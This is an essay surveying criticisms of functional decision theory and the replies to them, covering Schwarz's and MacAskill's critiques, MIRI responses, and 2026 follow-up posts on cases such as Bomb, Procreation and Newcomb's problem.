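Two readers argued that the situation is impossible. A commenter called artifax pointed out under Schwarz's post in January 2019 that the father must have had the same reason to procreate, so his own existence depended on his father's choice, and so on back. Eventually we reach an ancestor whose existence didn't depend on anyone's choice, and who would have chosen not to procreate, so none of his descendants would exist. The other reader, James, argued that the father's existence didn't depend on his own decision the way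 the agent's does, so he would have chosen not to have children. If he did have them, his choice must have been different in some way, and we can't infer anything about it from the agent's choice.

Schwarz replied to James that he had said only that the agent has *reason to believe* her father faced the same choice. CDT and EDT handle the case without paradox. Schwarz said he would accept correction from a proper application of FDT, but not from "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement".

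His answer works because the case can be made consistent. Suppose 95 of every 100 people in the agent's position have fathers who were in that position too and followed FDT. The other five have fathers who just wanted children. Nobody knows which kind of father they have. The chain of ancestors then ends with someone who wanted children, and each of the 95 fathers had the same reason to procreate as the agent does. With *q* at 0.95, an FDT agent values not procreating at 5 and procreating at 10, so she procreates.

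Schwarz also said he couldn't see even a meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. There is one, but it requires counting people who never exist. If FDT recommends procreating, all 100 people exist and have miserable lives worth 1,000 in total. If it recommends not procreating, only five exist, and their happy lives are worth 500 in total. Procreating therefore produces a higher total, even though the average life is ten times better without it.

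A third reply is that CDT and FDT agents face different problems. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued in January 2022 that a CDT agent can choose between a good life and a bad one, whereas an FDT agent has to choose between a bad life and no life. Heighn made the same objection and proposed a variant, Procreation*, in which the father followed the same theory as the agent. In this variant, FDT agents procreate and live miserably. CDT agents don't procreate, but neither did their fathers, so they almost certainly don't exist. Heighn therefore counts Procreation* as a win for FDT. Another reader objected that anyone making this decision already exists.

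Schwarz didn't answer the January 2022 comment on his blog. The blogger omnizoid, who debated Heighn about the case, wrote in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that if the world is rigged against rational agents, being rational won't always benefit them. But Heighn's objection depends on what we count as the same problem. An FDT agent and a CDT agent who both have FDT fathers have the same options and would get the same result from each. Their problems differ only if we work out the results as an FDT agent does, by supposing that FDT had a different output. In Procreation*, the two agents instead have different fathers, because we keep the description "my father followed my theory" the same for both.

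### Three ways to measure success

The simplest measure is how much an agent gets in the situation she is actually in. By this measure, CDT agents do better in Blackmail and in the transparent Newcomb problem when the box is full. But applying it requires deciding when two agents are in the same situation. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz imagines a dinner where guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu and guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT, because the two groups had different options.

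Schwarz thinks two agents face the same choice only if all the relevant facts outside their control are the same. In Newcomb's problem, those facts include what is in box B. So he thinks we should compare one-boxers with two-boxers when box B is full for both, or empty for both. In either case, the two-boxers get $1,000 more. FDT's defenders put everyone who faces the predictor into one group, where the one-boxers are richer. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his grouping without begging the question, but he doesn't think anyone else can justify theirs either.

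A second measure is how well a disposition serves an agent over a lifetime, including its effect on which situations the agent gets into. An engineer would want to know this before building an agent. Schwarz accepts that the question is sensible and that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average, but he doesn't think this is the right test of a decision theory. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how the agent came to face them.

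*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) calculates when agents in Newcomb's problem earn more by having a theory that recommends one-boxing. Two-boxers always get the extra $1,000, so one-boxers earn more on average only if having their theory raises the probability of a full box by more than $1,000 / $1,000,000, or 0.1 percentage points. The paper compares EDT with CDT, but the same calculation applies to FDT, since FDT agents also one-box. So the engineer should build a one-boxer if the agent's theory affects the prediction, even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, and a two-boxer otherwise.

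James preferred this second measure. He compared thought experiments to software tests, where each problem is a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and a theory passes if it picks the highest-scoring strategy. He claimed that only FDT passes every test. Schwarz replied that someone has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his post. Scoring a whole strategy, including its effect on the predictor, already assumes that the second measure is right.

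### Fair problems

The third measure counts only fair problems. Yudkowsky and Soares need some such restriction because any theory can lose if someone sets out to punish it. They imagine a rule that tells you to pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It is a terrible rule, but its followers would do well if a predictor rewarded them for following it. Defenders of CDT say that Newcomb's problem is similar, because it rewards people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the box for anyone who predictably one-boxes, whatever their reasons.

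They therefore limit their claim for FDT to problems where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair dilemma where FDT loses.

In his referee report, Schwarz asked what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it refers to what would happen had the agent acted differently, defenders of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control. He could vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thought it was tailored to FDT.

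He is right that this standard can't settle the argument. To count Newcomb's problem as fair, we have to say that the contents of box B depend on the agent's behaviour, and a defender of CDT denies that they do in any sense that matters. But the standard isn't entirely made to fit FDT, since anyone could agree that we shouldn't judge a theory by cases where someone punishes people for believing it.

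Even that claim is hard to state precisely. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, their example of an FDT agent. Fiona always loses, and a CDT agent might win. The outcome depends only on what the players do, but the game seems unfair to Fiona, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general way to turn it into an equivalent game for a CDT agent. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) uses a similar problem to argue against any theory whose followers are supposed to do at least as well as everyone else in every fair problem. For any such theory, there is a problem in which its followers get $1,000 less than followers of some other theory. One response is to deny that the two groups face equivalent problems, but this would also affect how we compare theories in Newcomb's problem.

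### Newcomb's Revenge

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz described a case where one-boxers do worse. The boxes and options are the same as before, but the demon has tried to detect what you would do in the *original* Newcomb's problem. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you would two-box there and left it empty if you would one-box. Everyone, including FDT agents, takes both boxes in the new case. If the demon is right about them, people who would one-box in the original problem get $1,000 and people who would two-box get $1,001,000.

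Schwarz sees no reason to call Newcomb's Revenge less fair than Newcomb's problem, since each demon rewards people for having a certain disposition. But Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and excluded that case because it punishes agents for what they would do in a different problem. The two problems do differ in this way, because in Newcomb's problem you can get the million by being someone who one-boxes in it, while in Newcomb's Revenge nothing you would do in the problem itself affects what is in the box.

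The engineer only needs to know how often her agent will meet each demon. If both demons are 99% accurate, a one-boxer gets $979,000 more on average than a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem and $980,000 less in Newcomb's Revenge. So she should build a one-boxer only if the original problem is at least slightly more common.

A commenter on Schwarz's post argued in April 2023 that situations that reward agents for following functional decision theory are far more common than situations that punish them for it. The commenter said that people constantly judge others' character to decide whether to trust them, and that being trustworthy benefits people in the same way as one-boxing, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that problems that favor the theory may be common if people care only about money, pleasure or years in prison, but that real people also care about each other, their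 integrity, their reputation and punishing unfair offers.

### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz also uses this to explain why evolution might produce creatures that cooperate and resist blackmail. They don't need to follow FDT, because a CDT agent with different desires will do the same things. If Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she wants the lowest total. If the clone stays silent, the total is 2 years if she stays silent too and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 either way. So silence is never worse and might be better. A CDT agent will likewise refuse a blackmailer if she is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in.

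Schwarz would therefore build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. She would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise. This alternative has a drawback in Blackmail. To refuse the $1 demand, the agent has to value her pride at more than $99,999, and she will then refuse however often the blackmailer makes mistakes. An FDT agent would pay once the error rate rose above 1 in 100,000.

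Heighn objected that this changes the problem instead of solving it. James added that it blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategy for achieving them. Schwarz replied that he meant to change the problem, because he was describing how to build an agent that does well for itself in realistic situations, and giving it other goals may be the best way to do that. This answers the question about evolution well, but it doesn't help a purely selfish agent decide what to do. Schwarz accepts that selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in a world like ours if they followed FDT, but he still thinks they should pay the blackmailer.

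## What did MacAskill take from Schwarz, and how did writers around MIRI reply?

MacAskill published *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong in September 2019. The researcher Carl Shulman had suggested the post as a quick way to find out why academic decision theorists and the LessWrong community disagree about FDT. MacAskill warned that it was sloppier than a philosophy paper and had few references, so we can infer little from a missing citation about where an argument came from.

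MacAskill had certainly come across Schwarz's post. He wrote that academic decision theorists had hardly discussed FDT in public and linked to one exception, which a commenter identified as Schwarz's. He also cited a "second bullet point", without naming its author, for the argument that no probability function can do what FDT requires. He almost certainly meant Schwarz, because this is the coherence worry in Schwarz's second complaint.

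MacAskill doesn't cite Schwarz for the other overlaps. Both thought "FDT agents get more utility" was too vague to assess. MacAskill quoted about a dozen passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares seem to mean different things by this, such as lifetime earnings, average earnings over many repetitions, and earnings in worlds the agent isn't in. Both imagined a world that punishes FDT agents (in MacAskill's, people burn them at the stake). Both also argued that if one mathematical truth were false, the rest of mathematics would fail too. MacAskill added that the laws of nature depend on mathematics, so when he imagines FDT having a different output, he imagines a world without atoms or electrons, where nothing has any value.

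MacAskill may have got these points from Schwarz, but another decision theorist could easily have thought of them independently. The critique omits Procreation, Schwarz's most unusual case, and mentions blackmail only in passing.

### From Blackmail to Bomb

Schwarz thought it would be insane to refuse the blackmailer but conceded that this was "not much of an objection". MacAskill turned a similar intuition into the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of her situation and of each act's payoff should take the act with the highest payoff. He argued that any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle, because an agent with no uncertainty doesn't need expected utility. A Bayesian might object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill replied that we are certain of whatever counts as our evidence, and that a similar principle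 for near-certainty would work too.

MacAskill's counterexample to FDT is called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and you will slowly burn to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to see which box you would take. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she put nothing there. Her predictions were wrong once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

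CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left. To see why, let *D* be the loss in dollars that she would consider as bad as this death, and assume that the predictor forecast what she would do on seeing the bomb. If she is disposed to take Left, she almost always finds it empty and pays nothing, so her average loss is 10⁻²⁴ × *D*. If she is disposed to take Right, she almost always pays $100. Left is the better policy when

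$$10^{-24} \times D < 100, \quad\text{that is,}\quad D < 10^{26}.$$

So she takes Left unless she thinks the death is worse than losing $10²⁶, roughly what the world economy would produce in a trillion years at its present size. The example would also work with a less accurate predictor. If she considered the death as bad as losing $10 million, she would take Left at any error rate below 1 in 100,000.

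This has the same structure as Blackmail. MacAskill added a general principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, but it isn't a neutral premise. A commenter pointed out that anyone who accepts it must also tell the rescued traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker problem to keep her money. The principle does make it clearer what defenders of FDT have to reject.

Another commenter thought Bomb relied on a bias about tiny risks of terrible outcomes. Most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. That makes the case less gruesome, but an FDT agent would still knowingly accept the fine to avoid a $100 fee.

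The case also depends on what the simulated person saw, which MacAskill doesn't specify. If she saw an empty Left box, she would have taken it, so finding a bomb there means the predictor made a mistake. A commenter worked out that an agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT, then takes Right like everyone else. The theories disagree only if the simulated person also saw a bomb. You then can't tell whether you are the simulation, but the commenter thought a selfish person should still take Right, because a simulation ends whatever she picks, while a real person who takes Left burns. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is you, so the agent has to care about her copies. The commenter considered this a real problem if UDT is meant for humans.

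### Judging a choice by the prior

Abram Demski of MIRI commented on a draft and replied again after publication. He argued that we should judge an agent's policy by the problem's prior, which is the probability of each situation she might face before she observes which one she is in. By that standard, complaining about the bomb is like complaining about a very favourable bet because you happened to lose it.

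Demski also argued that anyone stating a decision problem should have in mind a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into the situation. He called this the "construction", and it supplies the prior. In Bomb, it includes the predictor and her error rate. If MacAskill had described only a deadly box and a box that costs $100 to take, an FDT agent would have paid the $100 too. A CDT agent treats this version and Bomb the same way, because she considers only what is in the boxes now.

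MacAskill thought the prior was a poor standard. Suppose you used to expect that you would prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have now tried both and prefer hummus. He argued that an FDT agent would still have to choose avocado. Demski answered that a policy can depend on what you learn. Suppose you initially gave a 60% chance to preferring avocado, and the sandwich you prefer is worth 1 and the other 0. Always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.6 under the prior, while choosing whichever you turn out to prefer has an expected value of 1, so MacAskill's example fails. Ignoring what you see helps only when someone's prediction of your response affects what you get, as in Bomb.

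One weakness of the gambling analogy is that a gambler who has lost can't take back the bet, while someone looking at the bomb can still take the other box. Another MIRI employee, apparently the LessWrong user Vaniver, gave an example without this problem. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, $2 of her money against $1 of yours. After the toss, the loser can back out, and the predictor pays when she loses only if she predicts that you would pay when you lose. Suppose you call heads and the coin lands tails. Guaranteed Payoffs implies that you should back out, since paying would only lose you $1. But people who pay when they lose make $0.50 per bet on average (half of $2 minus half of $1), while people who back out make nothing.

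In Vaniver's example, an FDT agent takes the worse payoff half the time, so the disagreement isn't only about rare events. MacAskill could still say that it is better to be someone who honours such bets, but that the rational act once the coin has landed is to back out. Vaniver, who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* but wasn't writing on MIRI's behalf, acknowledged that considering more than what you can causally affect needs justification, and that the case for it hadn't been as compelling as it should be.

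### Predictors who don't simulate you

MacAskill's next objection was that FDT agents would two-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. The predictor only has to do better than chance, which she can do without running anything like your algorithm. She might ask where you are from, if Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, or paint the transparent box your favourite colour to tempt you. An FDT agent would presumably treat these as mere correlations and take both boxes. MacAskill thought this removed much of the reason for FDT, since the intuition for one-boxing never depended on how the predictor worked.

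Demski was sympathetic and said formal toy versions of FDT two-box more often than he would like. But he didn't think an FDT agent should always one-box against such crude methods. Vaniver agreed, saying that if the predictor only looks at your nationality, you can't affect her prediction by one-boxing, so you should take the extra $1,000. Another commenter noted that EDT may recommend the same choice. An Englishwoman who knows that the predictor never fills the box for the English learns nothing about its contents from her own choice. So MacAskill's nationality example doesn't work well against FDT. The case is harder if the predictor reads your face or knows your habits, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no rule that settles it.

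MacAskill also thought FDT's recommendations would change at an arbitrary point. Suppose a physical condition makes people likely to one-box and also mechanically causes the opaque box to be filled. An FDT agent two-boxes. Now suppose another agent looks for the condition and fills the box when she finds it. The FDT agent would presumably one-box, because someone is now making a prediction. We can imagine a series of increasingly sophisticated observers between these two cases, and FDT's recommendation has to change somewhere in that series.

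Vaniver denied that adding an observer makes this difference. In the simplest graph, the condition is still upstream of the decision, so the FDT agent keeps two-boxing. Demski and Vaniver also replied that sudden changes of advice are normal. If you are choosing between two hotels and one gradually raises its price, at some point you switch to the other.

The hotel comparison works only if dependence comes in degrees or the agent is unsure about it. At the point where you switch hotels, the two are almost equally good. Suppose an FDT agent thinks there is a probability *q* that a perfectly accurate prediction depends on her output. One-boxing gains her *q* × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so she switches when *q* passes 1 in 1,000, where the two options are equally good. But MacAskill's objection still applies if dependence is all or nothing and she knows whether the prediction depends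 on her output, because the value of one-boxing itself then jumps by $1,000,000 between two almost identical observers.

### Two calculators

Whether a predictor runs your algorithm also depends on what makes two algorithms the same. MacAskill imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It computes the same thing as ours in different notation if the sign means "positive" there, but something different if the sign means "negative". MacAskill thought nothing about the machines themselves determines which interpretation is right. He concluded that even when a predictor simulates you, whether she has run *your* algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

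Most philosophical theories of when a physical process carries out a computation allow one process to carry out very many at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match your decision algorithm. If it did, then supposing that your algorithm had a different output would require supposing a different economy too.

Demski agreed that this was a big challenge and that a good theory shouldn't have this result. He thought he needed an account of computation anyway, because he believes that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations it carries out. This reason for seeking an account won't persuade anyone who rejects his view of the mind.

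### Right acts and good procedures

MacAskill's most general objection was that Yudkowsky and Soares had mixed up a *criterion of rightness*, a standard for judging acts, with a *decision procedure*, a method for choosing them. In chess, whoever checkmates the opponent wins, but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early, than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, a utilitarian might do more good by almost never lying than by calculating the consequences of each lie.

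Philosophers offer CDT and EDT as criteria of rightness. MacAskill thought that Yudkowsky and Soares were recommending a decision procedure when they argued that FDT agents get more out of life, so he found it odd to present the theories as rivals. He added that the best procedure depends on the world you live in, and that it wouldn't be CDT, EDT or FDT, because no human brain could do the calculations for every decision.

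Schwarz had made a similar distinction when he asked what an engineer should build. MacAskill went further and proposed a replacement for FDT, *global CDT*, which uses causal consequences to judge acts, characters, rules and anything else we might evaluate. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for example because others can tell what you are like. He saw no contradiction, since the act and the character are different things.

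Demski replied that we could also evaluate the output of an algorithm for given inputs. If changing that output changes what the predictor's simulation does, then even by global CDT the best output in Bomb is "Left". He also argued that the theories aren't on an equal footing. CDT and EDT agents who could choose a procedure for their future decisions would pick FDT over their own theory in many of Yudkowsky and Soares's problems, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. Demski counts this against CDT and EDT because he thinks the best procedures should produce the best acts. MacAskill has no reason to accept that, since a utilitarian can also have good reasons not to think like a utilitarian.

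Demski sided with the critics on one point, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper had "dropped the ball" by not giving a setting in which "fair" has a rigorous definition. He suggested single-player games drawn as a tree of choices and chance events, where unfair problems can't arise. A UDT agent picks the plan that is best from the start of the tree, while a CDT agent wants each choice to be best from the point where she makes it. This setting gives "FDT does better" a precise meaning, which Schwarz had also asked for, but a defender of CDT can still ask why we should judge choices from the start of the tree.

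Demski and Vaniver were replying to MacAskill. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares seems to have published a direct answer to Schwarz's post. Demski pointed to Soares's essay *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, but it dates from 2017, before either critique.

### The argument in 2026

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog recommended Schwarz's and MacAskill's pieces, quoted Schwarz on whether CDT agents imagine impossible scenarios, and reused MacAskill's bomb and calculator examples.

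He also argued that FDT agents can't avoid impossible suppositions by using ordinary probabilities. Suppose an agent in the smoking lesion problem asks how well off she would expect to be if she learned that her algorithm outputs "smoke". She is then reasoning like an EDT agent, and she doesn't smoke. She could count only evidence about what *other algorithms* output, but the problem returns if the lesion is harmless and a separate algorithm checks for it and damages the health of anyone who has it. Her smoking is then evidence about that algorithm's output, so again she doesn't smoke. FDT therefore needs a link between algorithms that is more than a correlation, and nobody has defined one.

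This makes Schwarz's worry about impossible suppositions more pressing. But Bentham's Bulldog went too far in concluding that FDT never gives advice, since he himself made an exception for algorithms whose outputs always match. He also corrected his count of academic supporters, which had included Soares's co-author Levinstein, who doesn't accept FDT.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (July 2026), a reply by a published decision theorist, accepts that FDT is badly defined and proposes a substitute. A pragmatic FDT agent starts with CDT's recommendation. She then uses ordinary methods, such as comparing code or testing a predictor's record, to look for parts of the world that match her own decision process once she relabels the inputs and outputs. If she finds a likely match she can benefit from, she adopts the policy that does best, allowing for the chance that the match isn't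 real. Otherwise she follows CDT. The two calculators match under relabelling, and she can ignore the US economy until someone finds a match there that she could use.

This is a reasonable practical answer to the calculators, though it makes what the agent should do depend on which matches she is clever enough to find. It doesn't settle what to do about the bomb. *Pragmatic FDT* compares the predictor to an extortionist who attacks only companies that he expects to pay. Refusing is the better policy, even though a company that refuses will occasionally suffer for it. The post ends that discussion with "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and its author doesn't think the word "rational" settles who is correct.

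A few days later, Elias Schmied proposed giving up the word. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, he starts from the point, accepted by both sides, that if you could bind yourself in advance never to pay a blackmailer who predicts you well, you should. He then suggests committing now, in general, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He thinks that anyone who makes this "great commitment" will act as an FDT agent does. Decision theory would then be about which choices are rational, and commitment theory would be about how to make our future selves act irrationally when that benefits us.

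Schmied quotes MacAskill's charge that FDT and CDT aren't playing the same game, and accepts it. That removes the contradiction between the theories but gives up what Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show, that one-boxing and refusing blackmail are *rational*. A commenter Schmied addressed as Wei, apparently UDT's originator Wei Dai, objected that the meaning of "rational" mattered more than making the theory's advice palatable. Schmied suggested that rationality might have two facets.

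It is also doubtful that the great commitment turns a CDT agent into an FDT agent. In a comment on the post on Schmied's own site, someone he addressed as Eliezer, presumably Yudkowsky, objected that she would become "Son-of-CDT" instead. Such an agent keeps her commitment only where making it could still have affected the prediction. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for humans, because nobody was modelling us closely before we committed. But in Bomb, the predictor may have modelled you before you committed. If she ran her simulation and died before you made the commitment, making it can't have caused her to leave the box empty, so CDT gives you no reason to commit to taking Left.

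Schmied could say that you should act as you *would* have committed to act before the simulation, even though you never made that commitment. Schwarz and MacAskill deny this, though both accept that it can be worth binding yourself or becoming a certain kind of person in advance. Schmied doesn't think his proposal ultimately works. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he argues that the full LessWrong view makes sense only with further metaphysical claims, which he believes are true.
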